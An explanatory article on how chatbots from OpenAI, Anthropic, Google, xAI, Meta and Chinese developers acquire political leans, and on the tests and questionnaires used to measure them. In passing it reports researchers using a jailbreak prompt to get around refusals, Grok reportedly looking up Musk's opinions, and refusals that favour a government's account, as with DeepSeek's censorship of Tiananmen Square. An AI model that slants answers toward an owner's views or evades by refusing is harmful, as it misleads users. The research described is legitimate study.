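# Political and cultural values in chatbots from different developers

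## How a chatbot comes to have political and cultural values

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. Almost all current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese DeepSeek, run on large language models. A large language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which a developer tunes on text until the model predicts well how a text will continue. People ask these systems about taxes, abortion, religion and war, and the answers favour some positions over others in fairly regular ways. Researchers usually call this regularity the model's political or cultural values. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines ideology this way, as a stable pattern of expressed positions, and makes no claim about beliefs behind it. A *stance* is the position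 an answer takes on one issue, whether for, against or somewhere between. A *lean* is the average political direction of many stances.

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models, asked for 30-word answers, and had journalists sort the answers into left-leaning, right-leaning or mixed. One question was about campaign money in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government may not limit what companies and unions spend on political campaigns if they act independently of the candidates. OpenAI's model favoured revisiting the decision, while other systems set out several views, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), an account of the test in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság.

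The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that, in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro both gave answers opposing the death penalty, although their makers work in countries with very different rules on political speech. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" chatbots, still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. On trans rights, though, its answer was purely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position.

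Models from rival companies agree in some places and differ in others, although their developers start with much the same web text. How far can a developer override a political or cultural leaning that its model picks up from that text?

### Where values can enter

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the web. This produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. The developer doesn't write the web text, but it decides which sources to include and how heavily to weight each one. For example, according to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other datasets.

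Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled four pretraining collections used for three openly documented models. Only about 5% of the documents took a political side, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Political stances in the collections were also similar across eight policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96, even though the researchers had chosen model families whose training data did not overlap. They used language models to classify the documents, a possible weakness in a study of language models' politics, but checked the results against human labels and found that the classifiers missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones. Changing what a model learned from this data requires a new pretraining run, or at least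 a long extension of the old one, which for a leading model takes months and a great deal of money.

*Post-training* is everything done to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with the model learning to imitate example answers written by staff, contractors or other models. The developer has nearly full control over these examples, and there is much less text to rework than in pretraining. For OLMo 3, one of the models that Ceron and colleagues examined, the example answers came to 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the 4.05 terabytes of pretraining text. A developer can rebuild a set of that size in weeks. Its size alone is a poor guide to its influence, however. Little of it is political, but the political part leaned further left than any of the pretraining collections, with about 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If a rival's model writes the examples,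 the new model may also pick up some of that rival's lean.

Next, people, or an AI model working from written rules, compare answers and mark the better one. Developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those marks, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. The developer writes the raters' manual and can change it immediately, but the chatbot changes only after another round of training. A Business Insider investigation, which Snoswell cites, found that xAI's manual for its human "AI tutors" included instructions to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

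A manual does not control everything at this stage, partly because raters bring their own opinions. Communications of the ACM reported that when Fulay's research team gave more than 13,000 political statements to three reward models trained on human judgements, the left-leaning statements scored higher. The team suspected that the raters' subjective views were the cause. The base model also influences the reward model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". So even a developer that controls its ratings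 completely may get part of its reward model's values from pretraining, possibly another developer's.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator, either the developer or a business that builds on its model, places before every conversation. Editing it takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and Snoswell found that the company changed it daily during one controversy over Grok's posts. Even simple instructions can matter. When Andrew Hall and his coauthors told models to take a neutral stance, users judged the answers less slanted and better, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

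With *retrieval*, the system searches the web or another source while answering and uses what it finds. The developer picks the search tool and can favour or exclude sources, but publishers write the pages, and the user's wording affects the search. Answers can therefore change within hours of a news event without anyone at the company doing anything. The developer's choices can also have a large effect. Snoswell mentions reports that Grok checked Musk's opinion on controversial topics, and tentatively suggests that training on posts from X might explain it. Even if training caused the behaviour, looking up an opinion while answering is retrieval.

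*Filters* come last. They are separate checks that block a request or a finished answer. The developer runs them and can change them within hours, sometimes because a government requires it, as China's does. Snoswell gives the example of DeepSeek, which censors discussion of Tiananmen Square.

Pretraining, example answers and ratings change the model itself. The system prompt, retrieval and filters are separate from the model and may be different or missing depending on where it is used. The same model can therefore answer differently in a company's app, through the programming interface that researchers tend to use, and on a private computer, if the company has released the weights. A study that tests only one of these versions may not have tested what the public sees.

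### Why comparing developers is only roughly an experiment

To test cleanly how a developer's intentions affect a chatbot's values, one would give several companies identical copies of one base model, randomly assign each company a direction to steer it, and compare the results. Outsiders cannot run this test on commercial chatbots, so researchers look for a *natural experiment*, in which events outside their control assign a treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a draft lottery sends some young men into the army and leaves others at home regardless of their earning power, so economists can compare the two groups' later wages almost as if they had run a trial.

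Rival chatbots learn from similar text, but different companies finish their training, and their answers differ. Comparing them can't isolate the effect of a company's intentions, because those intentions weren't randomly assigned. A company that wants a right-leaning chatbot will also differ from its competitors in its staff, its raters, its extra data (posts from X, in xAI's case), and the size and release date of its model, and any of these could affect the answers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The descriptions differed by the region where the developer was based, and also between American companies, with Google and xAI at opposite ends. The title makes a stronger claim than the study's design can support, and the researchers write that they did not aim to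 identify causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

Comparing models from the same company comes closer to an experiment than comparing models from different companies. Two versions of Grok, before and after a change by xAI, share much that Grok and Gemini do not, and a base model and the chatbot made from it share all of their pretraining. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven such base-and-chatbot pairs on which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven moved during post-training in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. With only seven pairs, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Pretraining text can't explain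 a difference between two models that share it, but the study doesn't establish whether anyone at Alibaba intended the change. On domestic policy, Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. Both results may be right, since views on welfare spending and on China's disputes can have different sources.

### A three-part model

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep these possibilities apart. For model *m* and issue *i*:

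stance of *m* on *i* = shared component on *i* + developer effect of *m* on *i* + measurement error

The *shared component* is what models from all developers have in common on that issue, regardless of cause. The *developer effect* is the part due to choices that only one developer made. *Measurement error* is the part that comes from the test, including its wording, the order of the options, and random variation between runs.

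This invented example has three models and two issues. A score of +1 means full agreement with the US Democratic Party's position, and −1 means full agreement with the Republican Party's.

| Model | Tax on large fortunes | Gun licences |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Suppose rewording a question typically moves a score by about 0.1. On the tax, the three models share a stance of about +0.5 and differ by no more than this noise. On gun licences, A and B score about +0.45, and C scores more than a point lower. If we take A and B as the baseline, C's score is the shared +0.45 plus a developer effect of −1.05, with negligible error. All three models learned from the same web text, so the gap must come from something specific to C's developer.

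The similar answers in the tax column show that the scores have a shared component, but they don't show where it came from. Web text might supply the whole +0.5. Or it might supply +0.2, with the other +0.3 coming from rating manuals that the three companies wrote along similar lines because they hire similar people and worry about similar headlines. Or B and C might have trained on A's outputs. The table would be the same in every case.

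If the developers of A and B never tried to shift their models on the tax, those models' scores don't show how firmly the lean is fixed. Only C's results are informative here, and only on the issues its developer worked on. If the developer tried to shift both positions, the one on guns was easier to change than the one on the tax, but if it worked only on guns, the tax scores don't test how easily that lean can be changed. Grok and the Chinese models are therefore especially important in any comparison of developers, because xAI set out to shift its model and Chinese companies work under state rules on content.

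The developer effects also depend on the choice of baseline. If the shared component on gun licences were the plain average of all three models, it would be +0.1, and A and B would show developer effects of +0.4 and +0.3, even though their developers may have done nothing. Choosing the right baseline requires outside knowledge of what each company did.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a decomposition of this kind on a nonpolitical subject. Seven models scored the same material for qualities such as integrity. On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores came from the material, 33.4% from steady differences between providers, and the remaining 32.2% from neither. The calculation counts a difference between providers as steady only if it holds across every item. If a developer changed its model on a single topic, the effect would therefore appear mostly in the remainder, along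 with the noise, and only repeated questioning on that topic could separate the two.

Repeating a test removes only some of its error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging reduces the noise from prompt wording and repeated runs, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, remains unless researchers vary that choice. Some of these effects are large enough to reverse a finding. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), a one-line clarification of the answer scale changed both the size and the direction of the political divide in the models' choices. *Forced-choice* tests, which make the model pick from a few given answers, can also be distorted by the order of the options. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics*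 (2025) cites work in which models' answers to political surveys could become statistically random after a correction for their tendency to favour options in certain positions.

### Left of what?

The numbers in the table depend on the standard used to decide what counts as left-leaning. The Decoder counts opposition to the death penalty as left-leaning and notes that a majority of Americans have supported the penalty for decades. In the European Union, where every member state has abolished the death penalty, opposing it is the ordinary position.

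Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it means distance from a neutral point, and nobody has a good definition of political neutrality. They had 43 models vote on bills from Congress, rule on Supreme Court cases and answer a national survey, and then placed the models among the legislators, justices and voters who had faced the same questions. Many models were moderate on average, but a single model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. Similarly, Model C in the invented table has an average of −0.1, close to the centre, but is not centrist on either issue.

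Other ways of measuring slant also have weaknesses. Hall used the slant that users perceive, and he concedes that this method is imperfect. A questionnaire's result can depend on how its items are written. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) points out that a model that agrees with every item can drift towards the edge of the political compass, a popular two-axis quiz, because of how the quiz scores agreement. Some differences between models also don't run from left to right. Buyl and colleagues found that the largest difference among their models ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, but the next largest separated criticism of China from support for a multipolar, free-market world order. No American party scale would detect that second difference.

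Refusals are hard to score on any scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer questions in two political quizzes that its researchers gave to seven chatbots. Scoring a refusal as zero, the midpoint, treats it as a stance between the two sides. An answer that lays out both sides does take such a stance, but a refusal takes none. Suppose a model answers four questions out of ten, each at +0.8, and declines the other six. Its average is +0.8 over the questions it answered, but +0.32 if the refusals count as zeros. The lower average makes the model look far more moderate, although none of its answers was moderate.

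A chatbot's refusals can also favour a side. A chatbot that criticises one party's leader but declines to criticise the other's treats them unequally, and one that won't discuss a massacre leaves the government's account unchallenged. Even when a model does answer, a neutral score can be hard to interpret. Bladon and Bent warn that their near-neutral base models might have no preference between countries, or might have one that a forced choice doesn't reveal.

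## What Western developers say they aim for, and what their own tests report

Among the large American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have described their aims on political topics in the most detail. Those aims matter when comparing how chatbots behave, because we can tell how firmly a political lean is fixed only if the developer tried to remove it.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model never to steer users towards an agenda of its own. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI's sample answer on raising taxes for the wealthy covers revenue and fairness, then investment and capital flight, and gives no verdict. But the model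 shouldn't hedge where no real moral disagreement exists, and it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

OpenAI treats declining to discuss a polarising event as an agenda in itself, because silence favours the status quo. Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the massacre and China's censorship of it, while an answer that covers only the square's cultural importance counts as a violation.

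Objectivity is a default that users, and businesses that build on the model, can override with an explicit instruction. If a business tells the model to oppose affirmative action and a customer then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, OpenAI's approved answer begins with "No", even though the customer may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself, where the company pledges never to use system messages to compromise objectivity intentionally. According to the same post, models may not behave as the spec describes, because OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of what they do, and training sometimes teaches them things that conflict with it.

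In January 2025, OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American AI industry. A spokesperson called this streamlining and said the Model Spec was still in force, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). OpenAI revised the spec again in August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* lists no change to the political rules, but it mentions clearer guidance on questions with false premises, which could affect answers to loaded political questions.

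Anthropic aims for what it calls "political even-handedness". *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviours the company wants: Claude should keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, stay factually accurate, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to argue for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise. Anthropic pursues this partly in post-training, where since early 2024 it has rewarded answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. The system prompt on Claude.ai also tells the model to follow the listed behaviours, and Anthropic has found that this prompt can make a substantial difference. Businesses that use Claude through the programming interface don't have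 to keep to the list. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on the character and conduct it wants from the model, keeps most of the same wording.

Google and Meta have published less. Google's guidance is that its Gemini app should offer several perspectives on subjective topics. From 2024 the company also had Gemini decline many election questions, which fits the refusals Brookings recorded. Meta is the only one of these four companies to name the direction of the bias it wanted to correct. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and that it wanted to remove this bias and have Llama explain both sides.

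### Three aims that share a name

People use "neutral" for at least three aims: taking no side, presenting both sides, and stating the facts whoever they favour. A chatbot can do all three in one answer when asked whether to tax the wealthy more, but not when asked whether Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election. Taking no side would mean withholding the result, and presenting both sides would mean including claims of fraud that courts rejected. Stating the facts means saying that he won, which many Republican voters would consider partisan.

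OpenAI deals with this by sorting questions. Factual questions get the best-supported answer, moral questions get a survey of views, and a few moral questions get a verdict. Most of the political judgement is then in the sorting, such as deciding whether "Is a fetus a person?" and "Is this voting law racist?" are factual or moral questions. Under the spec, the model should also give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but these can conflict when a view is popular and poorly supported. Anthropic has a similar difficulty because it asks for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and whether a consensus exists depends on whose views are counted, as with the death penalty in America and Europe.

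Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that complete neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what it is and because data, algorithms and users all introduce slant. But they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting several reasonable views, or labelling a slant openly. Others apply to a whole system, such as disclosing how the developer built it. One applies to the market, where users could choose among models with different slants. Each has a drawback. Refusal, for example, is easy to apply equally to everyone, but it gives the user no answer, and under OpenAI's rules it would usually count as a failure.

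Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, who makes a more radical objection. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and he complains that researchers who treat a left lean as a fault are in effect arguing against that training. If he is right, part of the shared component comes from aims that most companies share, and removing it would mean giving up some of those aims. His argument is stronger for "harmless" than for "honest", because conservatives and progressives often disagree about what counts as harm. A company that writes a rule against harmful speech may therefore take a side without meaning to.

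### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test of November 2025 used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics that divide Americans, such as healthcare. Each pair contained the same kind of request from each political side, for example a persuasive essay for the Democrats' policy and another for the Republicans'. The pairs covered nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about the model's opinion. The model answered each request separately, and a second model judged whether the two answers matched in depth, willingness and strength of evidence. Three full paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would fail. Every pair had equal weight in the average.

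| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its developer's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because, as the last column shows, Claude had a prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no prompt and ran in a low-effort reasoning mode. Anthropic included system prompts where they were publicly available and concedes that such differences may have affected the results. The scores compare a model plus its instructions with a model alone, so they can't show which company's training produced the more even-handed model. Gemini came first without any prompt, so a high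 score doesn't require one.

The grader also recorded how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. The other two models, including Gemini, did so less often, even though Gemini was the best at treating the two sides equally. These results can differ because a model can write equally good one-sided essays for both sides, and a person who asks for only one of the essays won't see the opposing view.

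A model can also score high here and still lean politically. In most of the tasks, the model argues, writes or analyses on request, and only the opinion questions come close to testing its default stance. Grok 4 scored 96%, yet Grok leaned left in the Washington Post's test the following year. The Post used a later version and different questions, but the two results would be compatible even if the version had been the same.

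### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had reported a test that varied the user's slant. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, running from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. On the Mexican border, for instance, the liberal extreme complains of racist militarisation and the conservative extreme of an invasion. A grader model looked for five faults in each answer:

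- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing without a valid reason

It combined them into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's previous models. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% cut from these values is only three or four hundredths on the scale. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced almost no bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This could be because the models lean left and so are more likely to go along with liberal users, or because the charged liberal questions happened to be worded more forcefully.

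The total score doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. If one model offered left-wing opinions in 5% of its answers and another offered right-wing opinions in 5%, the two could receive the same score. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* makes a related complaint, that OpenAI never defines bias and instead targets particular behaviours. OpenAI calls its five faults an operational definition, which is reasonable for a company trying to fix a product but much less useful for comparing developers' leans.

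OpenAI's most quoted number comes from separately applying the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. It estimated that under 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes, homework and computer code. If, for illustration, one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased and the estimate would still hold. If only one in a thousand did, up to 10% could be. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Its evaluation leaves out web search, so it doesn't cover slant that comes from search results.

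### Companies as their own examiners

Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, each of which was also one of the models being tested. A grader from the same family might score familiar phrasing higher. It may also have learned the same idea of fairness as the model it is grading, and would then miss the faults that the company missed in training.

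Anthropic's reply is fuller. It reran part of the test with other judges, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Across the models tested, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.86. Sonnet 4.5 also scored Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, which is evidence against crude favouritism towards Anthropic's own models.

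These checks don't support fine distinctions, though. The judges disagreed on 8% of pairs, which is more than the whole spread among the top four models. With so few models, the correlation also depends heavily on Llama 4, which scored far below the rest. Some of the disagreements weren't random. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, on a sample of 250 prompts, the judges differed most on Llama 4. Sometimes GPT-5 passed and Claude failed a pair in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or in which one side's case was better argued. The judges disagreed about what even-handedness is, and a third model can't settle that. Agreement between AI judges also can't rule out a slant they share, and Claude and GPT-5 may well share one because their training text overlaps so much.

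OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers that its own staff had created to illustrate the Model Spec. This check can show whether the grader applies OpenAI's standard correctly, but not whether a conservative or a socialist would accept that standard. OpenAI says the grading is strict and that even its reference answers don't get a perfect score.

A model's results can depend heavily on who tests it. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics and showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 had a refusal rate of 9% and scored 30 points below Grok on even-handedness. Both reports may be accurate, since the companies used different prompts and measures. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, so anyone can repeat its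 test with another judge.

All six models in Anthropic's comparison date from 2025. OpenAI published more recent numbers in 2026, but they measure compliance with its whole Model Spec, and political objectivity is only one part of that. GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The small drop between the last two doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Thinking is more politically slanted than GPT-5 Thinking.

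### The federal order on "woke AI"

The American government gave developers a commercial reason to care about these scores. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from slanting their answers towards what the order calls ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example. Developers must also not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

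The rule bans only judgements that are built in intentionally, so a company that wrote a political slant into its rating manual would break it, while one whose model absorbed the same slant from web text might not. In the three-part model, the ban therefore covers the developer effect but little of the shared component.

In October 2025 it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts. It also told them to obtain from vendors a way for users to report bad answers, and documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies on disclosure and does not set a passing score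 for a bias test. The order allows vendors to show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so a company can use tests of its own model to support its bid for a federal contract.

Anthropic had been training on its political traits since early 2024 and reporting bias assessments since February 2025, so this work began before the July 2025 order, although the timing of its November post fits Fortune's (2025) presentation of the post as part of the story of the administration's campaign. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have influenced much of the model's training. The clearest documented change after July 2025 was a modest update to Claude's system prompt, which added Anthropic's list of even-handed behaviours. Anthropic didn't attribute the update to the order, and the update didn't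 change the model's weights.

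## Political questionnaires given to many models

The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published reveal little about which political side a model's own answers favour. Researchers have often tried to measure this by giving chatbots the political quizzes that people take online.

### How answers become coordinates

Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the test-taker chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then calculates two scores from −10 to +10. The economic score runs from left to right, and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian.

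The website doesn't publish its formula, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed it from the scores of 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Changing the answer to an economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, so changing three answers this way can move a model's score by more than three points.

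Researchers give a chatbot the test using a script that sends each statement in a new conversation, along with the permitted answers and an instruction to choose one. Chatbots often reply in full sentences, so some researchers use a second model to match each reply to a permitted answer. Careful researchers also repeat the whole test several times.

Instructing a chatbot to choose an option, known as forced choice, changes how it behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, found that ChatGPT mostly declined to give political opinions when asked directly, but answered about 80% of the time when they made it pick an option.

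Suppose a model would hedge on all 18 economic statements but picks the milder left-wing answer every time it is forced to choose. Even if milder answers counted only a third as much as strong ones, the model would score about −3.3, well to the left of centre, although it would hedge if someone simply asked it about taxes.

### Rozado's comparisons of 2024 and 2025

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba. He ran every test ten times on each model in December 2023 and January 2024. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it used so many tests.

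On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is left-wing and libertarian. Rozado also used iSideWith, a quiz that measures agreement with real parties. In its American edition the models agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians. In the British edition they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

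The Nolan Test, unlike the others, classed most of the same models as centrists, and Rozado couldn't explain why. A researcher who had used only that test would have reported that chatbots were moderate.

The models also differed in how often they gave usable answers. GPT-4 failed to do so in 33% of its responses, mostly because it said it had no political preferences, while one version of Gemini failed in under 1%. Rozado's script repeated the question up to ten times after each failure. GPT-4's scores are therefore based partly on answers it gave only after repeated requests, while Gemini's are based mostly on first attempts.

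Rozado accepted that forced choice is unlike ordinary use. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, therefore combined the quizzes with three measures of longer text:

- how closely a model's wording resembled that of Democratic or Republican members of Congress
- whether its policy recommendations for the United States leaned left or right, as judged by another model
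- how positively it wrote about politicians, judges and journalists associated with each side

The fourth measure in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* was a set of three political orientation tests, on which the chatbots again averaged left of centre on both the economic and the social axis. Most chatbots also leaned left on the other three measures, to varying degrees. Rozado combined all four measures into a single ranking.

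The agreement between the measures is stronger evidence than the ranking. A model's rank depends on how much weight each measure gets, and the measures capture different things. For example, a model can use a phrase that Democrats favour while arguing against a Democratic policy. Rozado also notes that he worked mostly from an American standpoint, so the ranking might differ from another country's standpoint.

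### More recent comparisons

The University of Copenhagen's press release *Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a study led by Stephanie Brandl, with data from February and March 2026. Her team tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from the Danish candidate tests of 2022 and 2026, quizzes that match voters with candidates. All the models came out at the centre or to the left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

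The team then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. Models that scored at or left of centre also recommended a free-market party too often, so a chatbot's own position is a poor guide to its recommendations. The university describes the models as a group, so its results are evidence of a common direction but can't be used to rank the developers.

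*Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, released between April 2023 and September 2024. It used questions from American opinion surveys instead of the usual quizzes. It measured partisan lean with questions on the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles various issues better. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in random order.

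In the preprint of the same study, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain how they scored the answers. They sorted them into pro-Democratic, neutral and pro-Republican, subtracted the Republican share from the Democratic share, and then reduced the result for models that answered inconsistently. The reduction uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the three categories:

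score = (Democratic share − Republican share) × (1 − entropy / maximum entropy)

A score of +1 means that every answer was Democratic, and −1 means that every answer was Republican. These invented cases show that the penalty for inconsistency can be severe.

| Democratic / neutral / Republican answers | Difference in shares | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
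| 60% / 20% / 20% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The last model gives three times as many Democratic answers as Republican ones, yet scores almost zero. A low score can therefore come from inconsistency as well as moderation.

Forty-one models gave enough usable answers for a score, and the average was 0.23. Peng and colleagues classed 10 as left-leaning (above 0.4), 19 as centre-left (0 to 0.4) and 12 as centre-right (below 0). None scored below −0.4, their cut-off for a strong right lean.

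Google's models didn't share one measured lean. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.80, but two versions of Gemma 2, with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters (the weights whose count is the usual measure of a model's size), had the lowest scores in the study, −0.39 and −0.37. The highest score was 1.00, for both Claude 3 Sonnet and InternLM2.5-20B, a model from a Shanghai laboratory. The gap between Google's own models was therefore almost as wide as the gap across the whole study.

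Peng and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a model's region and its partisan lean, but they tested so few models that they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their prompts also told every model that it was in the United States, which might have hidden some regional differences. When a model wouldn't answer, the researchers tried a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to get around its restrictions, which told it to play a character free of its usual rules. The ordinary and jailbreak prompts produced similar overall patterns for most models, but answers obtained with a jailbreak don't show how a model responds by default.

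### How stable the scores are

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass statements and the four answer options, but left out the instruction that forces models to pick one. Three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers. The model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, gave usable answers to 76% of the statements.

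The researchers then read 100 of the answers that the test couldn't score. Sixty-three argued both sides of the issue, 22 argued one side, and only six were refusals.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten versions of the question that came before each statement. When they told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its economic score fell from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across the versions. For instance, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the question asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the question asked for its "view".

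Next, they had the two models write short texts, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. On roughly a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test now mostly disagreed. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right, so the multiple-choice test may have exaggerated how left-wing these models were.

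In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, by contrast, newer models' economic scores moved about 0.65 points to the left on average when the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, although the comparison was too small to rule out no change. The format clearly affects the size of the lean, but nobody yet knows in which direction it usually shifts scores.

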